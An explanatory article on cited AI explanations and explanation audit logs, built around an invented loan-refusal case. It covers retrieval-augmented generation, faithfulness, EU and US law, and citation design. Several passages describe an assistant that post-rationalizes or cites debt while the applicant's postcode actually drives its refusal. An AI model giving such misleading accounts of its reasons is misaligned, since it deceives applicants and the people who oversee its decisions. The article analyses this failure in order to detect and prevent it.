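# Explaining AI recommendations with citations and keeping audit logs of the explanations

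## What cited explanations and explanation logs are

A *cited explanation* is a set of reasons that an AI system gives for its advice, each with a reference to a document where the reader can check it. For example, a lender's assistant that advises refusing a loan might cite the lender's own policy, and a hospital's assistant might cite a clinical guideline. An *explanation log* is a record of the advice, the reasons and the documents, which the organization using the system keeps so that someone can review the case long afterwards.

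The reasons explain a *recommendation*, which is an output that advises a person or organization what to decide or do. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret a definition in the EU's AI Act, list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as the four broad kinds of output. A proposal to hire a candidate is a recommendation if a person will evaluate it, but becomes a decision if the organization applies it automatically.

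### The loan case

Suppose a lender's loan officers use an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. An applicant earns €4,000 a month and owes €1,840 in monthly payments, which is 46% of income. The lender's policy caps this share at 43%, and the assistant recommends refusal. It explains that the payments exceed the cap, citing the policy as source 1 and the applicant's bank statements as source 2. A loan officer reads the recommendation and explanation before deciding whether to approve the loan.

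The lender and the applicant are invented, but 43% was a real US limit. From January 2014, it was the highest debt-to-income ratio allowed for a General Qualified Mortgage, a category of mortgage that gave lenders certain protections from liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, replaced that limit with thresholds based on the loan's price in *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), then gave lenders until October 2022 to switch. A language model's training text very probably contains the old number many times, near words like "debt-to-income" and "limit". The assistant could therefore state the lender's cap correctly without using the lender's policy, because the cap happens to match the old US limit.

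### What the explanation and the log contain

A *claim* is a single checkable statement. The assistant's short explanation contains four explicit claims: the income is €4,000, the payments are €1,840, the payments are 46% of the income, and the cap is 43%. It also contains an implicit claim that the cap applies to this kind of loan, which a reader who checks only the numbers will miss.

An explanation log is a time-ordered record of recommendations, the explanations shown for them and the evidence behind both. The idea comes from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an *audit trail* as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct a sequence of events, and its definitions of *audit log* include a record that gives documentary evidence of specific events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*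 (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a wider audit trail for language models, one that covers the whole life of a system, from training data through testing and release to monitoring, including the approvals and waivers that people gave along the way. This audit trail is also *tamper-evident*, meaning that a later change to the record leaves a detectable trace.

An explanation log is narrower than a record of model releases and approvals because it covers individual cases. It records what the assistant recommended about a particular applicant on a particular day, the words the loan officer saw, and the version of the policy in the model's input. An investigator with only the release and approval record could learn who approved the model, but not what the officer read.

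*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred rather than summarize it afterwards. This standard is hard to meet with a language model because the model also generates the explanation, which may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. A log that preserves exactly what the assistant wrote may still be an inaccurate account of that computation.

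### Who reads them

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argued that asking whether a system is interpretable is the wrong question, because the answer depends on who is asking. *XABPs* (2025), which is about explaining automated business processes, applies a similar idea to lending. The applicant wants a rejection explained in plain language, the employee handling the loan needs to know what to do next, and the compliance officer or auditor has to establish that the process was traceable and legal.

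According to *GFGE* (2026), an affected user, here the applicant, needs to know why the outcome occurred and what could change it. The applicant's payments are 46% of income, above the cap of 43%, and cutting them by €120 a month would bring the ratio down to the cap. The applicant is also the person most likely to notice a wrong input, such as a debt that ended last month but still appears in the statements. They can only do this if the explanation includes the figures.

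A loan officer, by contrast, must decide whether to follow the system's advice. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do that, the officer needs reasons that can be checked against the file in a minute. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) discusses a medical equivalent, in which a clinician receives a high-risk alert about a patient and must respond quickly. An explanation designed around the clinician can leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most. Clinicians' needs also vary, since a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor differ in how much time they have and how much they trust automation. Similarly, a terse "46 against 43, refuse" may suit a busy loan officer but be nearly useless to the applicant.

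An auditor may have to investigate an AI recommendation months after it was made, without having been there at the time. Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank whose assistant answers customers' mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone made emergency changes. In many organizations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term auditability for the general requirement that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and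 did, both during the work and after it.

Financial regulators' definitions reflect these differences. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, found no agreed meaning of "explainability". US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which would suit an auditor. Under the OECD's definition, the people affected should be able to understand how the system arrived at an outcome. One explanation will rarely satisfy both groups, so the international guidance for insurers summarized in the paper calls for more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. The law does not yet meet all these readers' needs either. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the EU right to an explanation of a credit decision came into force before any duty to keep the record behind it.

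### Parametric memory and retrieved passages

Whether the assistant used the policy depends on how a language model produces its answers. During training, the model adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Much factual knowledge ends up spread across these parameters, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called *parametric memory*. It lets a model state a fact without having a document in front of it, but nothing in the answer identifies the training text behind the fact.

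Their alternative, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), fetches relevant passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. One neural network turned every chunk *z* into a list of numbers, **d**(*z*), and another did the same for the question *x*, giving **q**(*x*). The better the two lists match, the higher the chunk's probability:

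p(z | x) ∝ exp( **d**(z) · **q**(x) )

The system keeps the few best-scoring chunks, joins each one to the question, and has the language model compute how probable an answer *y* is given both. In the simpler of their two versions, it then averages over the chunks, weighting each by its retrieval probability:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Other systems put several passages into a single input along with the question. The lender's assistant would search the policy and the applicant's file, likewise put the matching passages into one input, and have the model write a recommendation with citations. If the lender changes its policy, it can replace the document without retraining the model.

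Retrieval adds a passage to the input, but the model still uses its parameters, so every word of the output depends on both. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, the retrieved document mattered for the first word and much less for the rest, and a model with no documents could complete the title from its opening. Their system also gave some correct answers when no retrieved passage contained the answer, which a system that only copies extracts could not do. So in the loan case, having the policy in the input does not establish that the 43% came from the policy.

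### Support, source faithfulness and reason faithfulness

A source *supports* a claim when its content establishes the claim. Checking this requires only the two texts, not the model. Suppose the bank statements showed payments of €1,480 and the assistant transposed two digits to get €1,840. The assistant did draw on the statements, and its advice did depend on the ratio it calculated, but the statements do not support €1,840. With the right figure, the ratio is 37%, which is under the cap, so the refusal has no basis. Support does not guarantee truth, because forged statements would still support a claim that matched them.

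*Source faithfulness* belongs to a citation. It requires that the source support the claim and that it also influenced the model in making it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, state this as three conditions: the document is among those the system retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. (Because support is one of the conditions, the transposed digits cost the assistant its source faithfulness too, strictly speaking; only the causal part survives.)

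The assistant could also produce "43%" from parametric memory of the old US rule and then cite the lender's policy, which happens to contain the same number. The policy would support the claim, and the applicant's ratio compared with the cap would be the real reason the assistant recommends refusal. Only the link between the policy and the number would be false. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, producing an answer first and then attaching a source that agrees with it, and later measurements confirm that models do it. The false link causes no error until the lender raises its cap to 48%. The applicant at 46% would then qualify, but an assistant working from memory would still recommend refusal at 43% and cite the policy, which no longer contains that number. Comparing the claim with its source would reveal the problem only after the policy changed.

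An explanation as a whole has *reason faithfulness* when its stated reasons are the ones that drove the recommendation. Suppose the assistant took both figures from the cited documents and calculated the ratio correctly, but recommended refusal because of the applicant's postcode and would have done so even at a ratio of 38%. Every claim is supported, every citation is source-faithful, and the policy justifies refusing this applicant, but the explanation is not reason-faithful. This would be unjust to the next applicant from that postcode with a ratio of 38%, because the assistant would again recommend refusal and give some other presentable reason.

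### Where the terms come from

These distinctions come from two lines of research, one on explaining models and the other on checking text against documents. In the first, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for clearly separating *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Both terms were already in use, but many papers conflated them. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model. They thought this might be the worst case, because the judge would rely on it.

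Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. In their hypothetical counterexample, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better choices, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and must deviate from it somewhere, so they asked for a measure of how faithful an explanation is. Reason faithfulness is their notion of faithfulness applied to a recommendation.

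*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines support. Under its standard, Attributable to Identified Sources, a source P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The claim must first make sense on its own at a given time, so "The limit is 43%" would have to become something like "this lender's policy currently caps monthly debt payments at 43% of monthly income". The test allows some inference, so a source that gives a musician's birth date and an album's release date can support a claim about the musician's age at the release. Likewise, the bank statements can support "46%" without containing that figure. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source and the truth of the claim to other tests.

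Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) brought the two lines of work together in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that support an output, and the same sources would serve if a different model had written the same sentence. *Contributive* attribution finds the sources that led this particular model to produce the output. If the assistant recalled its 43% from its training data, the lender's policy would be the corroborative source and some old web page about American mortgages the contributive one. They defined contributive attribution over training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source in question, so it does not cover a passage that the system retrieves when it answers. Wallat and colleagues extended the causal question to retrieved passages. They treat citations that a model writes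 along with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, open to the same doubts as any other.

It is debatable how much a reader loses when a citation has support but lacks source faithfulness. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree. That seems too strong in the loan officer's case, because the policy determines the cap wherever the model got the number. But the officer cannot infer from the citation that the assistant will follow the policy next time, and whether it will is the main concern for an auditor reviewing a thousand refusals.

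Most papers call a document's support for a claim "citation correctness", but some call it "faithfulness". A system advertised as producing faithful citations may therefore have passed only a test of whether the documents support its claims.

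## Establish what the law requires to be explained and recorded

In the EU, the two main laws that entitle a refused loan applicant to an explanation are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used a computer, and has a separate test for software that advises clinicians. None of these laws requires an explanation to cite its sources, but some require the stated reasons to be the real ones, which is much harder to guarantee with a language model.

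### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The dispute over the agency's reasons lasted years and reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

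CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to supply it. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. It had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let CK understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

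The Vienna court hearing this second case appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the agency told her. The information the agency had already given CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling used against her treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if nobody could verify such disclosures, any company could supply false ones and the right of access would be meaningless.

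The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result, because people cannot effectively contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows, without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula would therefore not have satisfied the duty on its own, however accurate it was.

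According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender could argue that its 43% cap is secret, but the authority or court would decide whether the person may see it.

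The phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement for reason faithfulness. An explanation fails the test if it gives reasons that would have justified the refusal but did not produce it. The ruling provides no method for finding such explanations, and CK's case was unusually easy because the disclosed score contradicted the refusal. A language model that recommends refusal will normally write an explanation that fits a refusal. If the lender's assistant based its recommendation on the applicant's postcode but cited debt, the applicant would see no contradiction.

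### Applying the ruling to the loan

The CJEU also suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a suggestion for making the explanation intelligible, and other forms of explanation may also be enough. In the loan case, the explanation could add that the applicant would have met the cap with monthly payments of €1,720, which is €120 lower, or with about €280 more income.

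The €120 comes from the lender's policy, however, not from the assistant. It accurately describes the procedure "actually applied" only if the assistant would have stopped recommending refusal at €1,720. If the assistant recommended refusal because of the postcode, the applicant could pay off the €120, apply again and be refused again. To make the statement safely, a lender has to run the assistant on the changed figures. The explanation also should not imply that meeting the cap guarantees a loan, since the policy may contain other conditions.

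Whether the applicant can use this right depends on the loan officer's role in the decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based *solely* on automated processing, and here a human makes the final decision. But the CJEU interpreted that phrase broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* summarizes the ruling as treating an automated credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. SCHUFA sold scores to other companies, so applying the ruling to a lender's own assistant would extend it slightly. An officer who recalculates the ratio, looks at the statements and sometimes overrules the assistant is probably making the decision, but one who approves every recommendation in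 twenty seconds probably isn't, even if the lender's written procedure assigns the decision to the officer. The lender will need evidence of the officer's actual role, such as how often officers depart from the assistant's advice.

EU consumer credit law narrows this gap. Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, even if the assessment is not solely automated. The directive excludes most mortgages.

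### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The lender is therefore the deployer of a system in a high-risk category, and also the provider if it built the assistant itself.

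*Article 86* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of AI systems to explain certain decisions to the people subject to them. The right applies when the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right also applies when an officer reads and considers the system's recommendation before refusing an application.

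Article 86 applies more widely but requires a less detailed explanation. It concerns the lender's decision, whereas the CJEU's reading of the GDPR concerns the mechanism that processed the data. The lender could probably comply by writing that an AI assistant compared the applicant's debts with a policy limit and recommended refusal, that a loan officer reviewed the file, and that the deciding factor was a ratio of 46% against a cap of 43%. The article does not mention sources, so the lender need not cite the policy or the bank statements. It also does not require the lender to write the explanation at the time of the decision or keep a copy. The lender could write one months later, when the applicant asks, and it might differ from the explanation the officer read. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in consumer lending it may add little to the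 GDPR and the credit directive.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Three other articles deal with records. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

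These provisions require much less than an explanation log. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those contents include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the match. Article 12 does not specify the fields for a credit assistant, though technical standards are to supply some of the detail. A log could satisfy a reasonable reading of "events" by recording that the assistant ran at 14:02 on 3 March, used model version 7 and returned "refuse" without an error. It would not include the words the officer saw or the policy passage in the model's input. The six-month retention period is also short. If an applicant learns in the eighth month that a neighbour with the same ratio got a loan, the lender may already have lawfully deleted everything the AI Act required it to keep.

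Regulators can also demand the logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights a way to obtain documentation kept under the AI Act. An equality body, for example, can ask the market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on the market), and the authority can then ask the provider or deployer. The AI Act gives the applicant no corresponding right to inspect the log, but they can use the GDPR to request a copy of any of their personal data still in it.

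### Which dates apply

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

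Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. The original timetable in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general start date, and the Omnibus does not change that date. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start date for all provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duty to keep logs takes effect.

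Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. It applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is Article 6, which is in the postponed part of Chapter III. One could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that list is already in the Act. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a stronger obstacle. As the European Union has now rewritten it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's start date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Deployers count as operators, and the rule covers every credit assistant in use in December 2026. Read literally, it leaves today's applicant with no enforceable right under Article 86. A court might still read it more narrowly, since the recital explaining the rule is mostly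 about sparing providers new certification, and an explanation to an applicant needs no technical standard.

The same transitional rule could keep an old assistant outside the logging duties well after 2027, as long as its design stays the same. But few language-model products stay the same for long, and a lender that switches to a new model after December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether that was a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

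### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

An applicant to an American lender would have a clearer right to an explanation and would not need to ask whether the decision was automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to both human and computer decisions. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. If the applicant requests them, the creditor has 30 days to reply. The creditor must give more specific reasons than its internal standards or policies, or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

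Adding a citation does not make a statement of reasons lawful. "Refused under the lending policy [1]" is unlawful as a statement of reasons, even though the policy may well support it, while "Monthly debt payments too high relative to income" is acceptable without a citation.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car. This requirement resembles the CJEU's "actually applied", and a notice that cited debt when the postcode was a principal reason would violate it. In other respects the American rule requires less. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant,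 so "length of residence" is enough, though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. Nothing suggests that the creditor should tell the applicant that €120 would have changed the decision. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The commentary distinguishes scoring systems from human judgment, and the loan case involves some of both. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. If a scoring stage left the application in a gray band and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from both stages. This second rule seems the closest fit for an assistant that writes a recommendation, although such an assistant is not quite a scoring system. On that reading, the lender cannot avoid responsibility for the assistant's hidden reasons by pointing to the officer's stated ones.

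The CFPB (2022) applied this requirement to AI in a circular, a short policy statement for enforcement agencies. It said that creditors had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex to yield them. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders who ticked the closest reason on the agency's sample form when none of the listed reasons was accurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so articles that cite them as current are out of date. The withdrawal had limited effect because the regulation and its commentary already required accurate, specific reasons.

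A later change matters more for the postcode case. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The changes it lists do not affect the duty to give reasons for refusal. But an applicant who suspects that a lender is using postcode as a proxy for race can no longer rely on results alone under Regulation B, and so depends more on the lender stating the real reason.

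The American retention rule is also broader than the European one. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires creditors to keep the application, the notice, the statement of reasons and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months after notifying a consumer. For business credit the period is generally 12 months. A creditor that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends. The rule very probably covers the assistant's explanation, because it is written information that the officer used in evaluating the application. However, a creditor whose system decides mechanically on the items entered into it may keep just those items, and so could end up with no record of any explanation apart from the notice.

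The commentary also lets a creditor discard the paper copy of a notice if its computer can regenerate all the pertinent information. This is sensible for a form letter filled in from a database. Extending it to a language model would be risky because the model may produce different reasons when given the same question again, so only the stored text shows what the officer or the applicant read.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

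The closest thing to a legal incentive for citations is in medicine. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work from medical information, must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so as not to rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria is still legal, but it counts as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

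*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old. The guidance is nonbinding, so a developer can meet the fourth criterion in another way. It recommends that the software or its labeling identify the sources to the clinician, with a date or version for a practice guideline, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output point out missing or corrupted inputs. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease names the guidelines it implements, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was absent from the record.

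The FDA excludes all urgent decisions because a clinician who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation cannot judge it independently, however good the citations are. It cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. The same reasoning would be a problem for a lender whose officers have a minute per file.

For a language model, the test is mainly whether the recommendation is supported. An assistant could therefore look fully reviewable even if it post-rationalizes, naming a drug from memory and then citing a guideline that matches. The FDA does say that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient helps the clinician. In the kidney example, a developer could supply that explanation from fixed rules, but a language model's explanation would itself be generated text.

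### Duties at a glance

The table shows the legal requirements as of December 2026. The FDA entry applies only if a developer wants its software to be exempt from regulation as a device.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The organization responsible for the data processing | The person subject to the decision | Procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Since 2018; CJEU ruling of February 2025 |
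| Explain a credit assessment (Directive 2023/2225) | Lender | Consumer | Clear explanation, including the logic of any automated processing | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| Explain a decision based on high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; probably little effect before 2 December 2027 |
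| Build in automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | Regulators and deployers | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Keep logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | Regulators | Automatic logs, normally for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Give reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B, § 1002.9) | Creditor | Applicant | Specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors used | In force; notice within 30 days |
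| Keep credit records (Regulation B, § 1002.12) | Creditor | Regulators and courts | Application, information used, notice and reasons, for 25 months (consumer credit) | In force |
| Let clinicians review the basis of advice (Cures Act, fourth criterion) | Software developer seeking exemption | Health professional | Identified sources, plain-language method, patient details and missing data | Statute of 2016; guidance of 29 January 2026 |

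## Generate the explanation with its citations

A system that writes cited explanations splits its sources into passages and searches for those relevant to the case. A language model then writes the explanation and links its claims to passages, and the system removes or marks any claim that has no source. Errors in splitting or searching limit the later steps, because the model cannot cite a passage that the search missed.

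### Splitting the sources into passages

OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* compares three sizes of passage to cite. Citing a whole document is simple but leaves the reader to find the relevant part. Citing exact lines saves the reader that work but is harder for the model. For most systems, OpenAI recommends citing about a paragraph. Each passage needs an identifier that stays the same from one run to the next. The model should usually write only this identifier, and ordinary software should use it to show the highlighted passage.

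Passage size can also change the recommendation. Suppose clause 4.2 of the lender's policy sets the 43% cap, and clause 4.5 exempts loans that pay off existing debts. If the system stores each clause separately and finds only clause 4.2, the assistant may recommend refusing an exempt applicant, with an accurate citation. If it stores the whole chapter as one passage, the assistant will receive the exemption too, but the loan officer will have several pages to read. Some systems let neighbouring passages overlap. An example in Google's *File Search* documentation uses passages of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), with up to 20 shared between neighbours. Twenty tokens would not reach from clause 4.2 to clause 4.5, so the lender would do better to split the policy by clause and attach each clause's exceptions to it.

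### Retrieving the right passages

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieval helps models cite sources. One test used FEVER, a collection of 185,445 factual claims to check against evidence. When a model cited sources as it wrote, retrieval raised its score for citing the right ones from 27% to 77%.

The quality of the retrieved text also affects the citations. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, had a language model rewrite their documents in the style of Reddit posts. The share of statements supported by their citations then fell from 50% to 29%, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from under 1% to 13%.

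A lender's policies from last year and this year may differ by a single number, such as a cap. A search based on similarity of meaning will rate them about equally, so the assistant could accurately cite a cap that no longer applies. Google lets developers label files and restrict a search to certain labels, so the lender could search only the policy now in force. The lender should find the applicant's records by application number, because a similarity search could return someone else's bank statement.

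### Linking claims and handling the unsourced ones

The model receives the passages with instructions for citing them. OpenAI suggests telling the model to cite only passages that directly support the text, never to invent an identifier, and to cite both sides when sources conflict. Software then extracts the citations and can reject any identifier that was not in the input.

Deleting an unsourced claim can make an explanation less honest. Suppose the assistant writes, without a citation, that the applicant lives in an area with many defaults. If a filter deletes that sentence, the officer sees an explanation that mentions only debt, with no sign that the postcode may have driven the recommendation. When an unsourced claim could have affected the outcome, the system should hold back the whole recommendation for review and keep the deleted sentence in the log. Background remarks, such as a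 definition of debt-to-income ratio, need only be labelled as unsourced.

### Citing while writing or afterward

A model can write its citations along with the text, or the system can finish a draft first and add citations in a second pass. Saxena and colleagues compared the two designs on four datasets: ALCE, which has 3,000 general questions with short documents; LongBench-Cite, which has 1,000 questions with long documents; REASONS, which has 12,723 items that call for a citation to the scientific literature; and FEVER. Nearly all the systems used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024.

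In the table, the first figure in each pair is for citing while writing and the second for citing afterward. "Plain" systems add only retrieval, while "advanced" ones add further steps.

| Dataset | System | Coverage (%) | Correctness (%) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Plain | 34 / 62 | 32 / 34 | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| ALCE | Advanced | 37 / 75 | 21 / 42 | 17.2 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | Plain | 58 / 78 | 17 / 9 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
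| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 65 / 78 | 12 / 12 | 17.5 / 9.7 |
| REASONS | Plain | 80 / 81 | 28 / 27 | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| REASONS | Advanced | 97 / 99 | 27 / 26 | 9.6 / 6.6 |
| FEVER | Plain | 70 / 75 | 77 / 67 | 3.0 / 2.8 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 27 / 74 | 94 / 77 | 3.4 / 2.4 |

*Correctness* here combines precision (the share of the citations given that were right) and recall (the share of the right citations that were given). *Coverage* is the share of the right citations that appear in the response. This definition seems to match recall, but the two figures can differ widely. The advanced system that cited afterward on ALCE had 75% coverage and 32% recall, so the coverage figures need some caution.

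Citing afterward had higher coverage in every row. It had lower correctness on three of the four datasets, though often by very little. The advanced systems that cited afterward were always faster, but the plain systems that did so were slower on three datasets. The plain rows are the fairer comparison, since the advanced systems differ in much more than when they cite.

On ALCE, a model that added citations after writing its answer scored 88% for correctness without retrieval and 34% with it. This result, which the table omits, is hard to believe. It contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most, and the paper does not explain it.

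Two annotators from a university library also judged 100 responses for each system and dataset. They found adequate support for every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterward and 69% of those with citations added during writing. They found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. Newer models would probably do much better.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing, with good retrieval, for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision is critical, as in strict verification of claims. A loan refusal is high-stakes and also requires precision, so both recommendations apply. They prefer adding citations afterward because it gives broad coverage, which is valuable in a research summary that draws on dozens of papers. But a loan file has only a handful of relevant sources, and each citation has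 to be right. The lender would probably do better to have the assistant cite while writing and then check the citations separately.

### Why citing afterward invites post-rationalization

A second pass that adds citations looks for a passage that agrees with a finished sentence. If the assistant wrote "43%" from memory, the search will still find clause 4.2 and attach it, so the citation doesn't show whether the assistant took the figure from the clause.

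The comparison above could not detect this because, on FEVER, the systems that cited afterward received a fixed statement and had to find a source for it. The source could not have influenced a statement that already existed, yet a matching citation still counted as correct.

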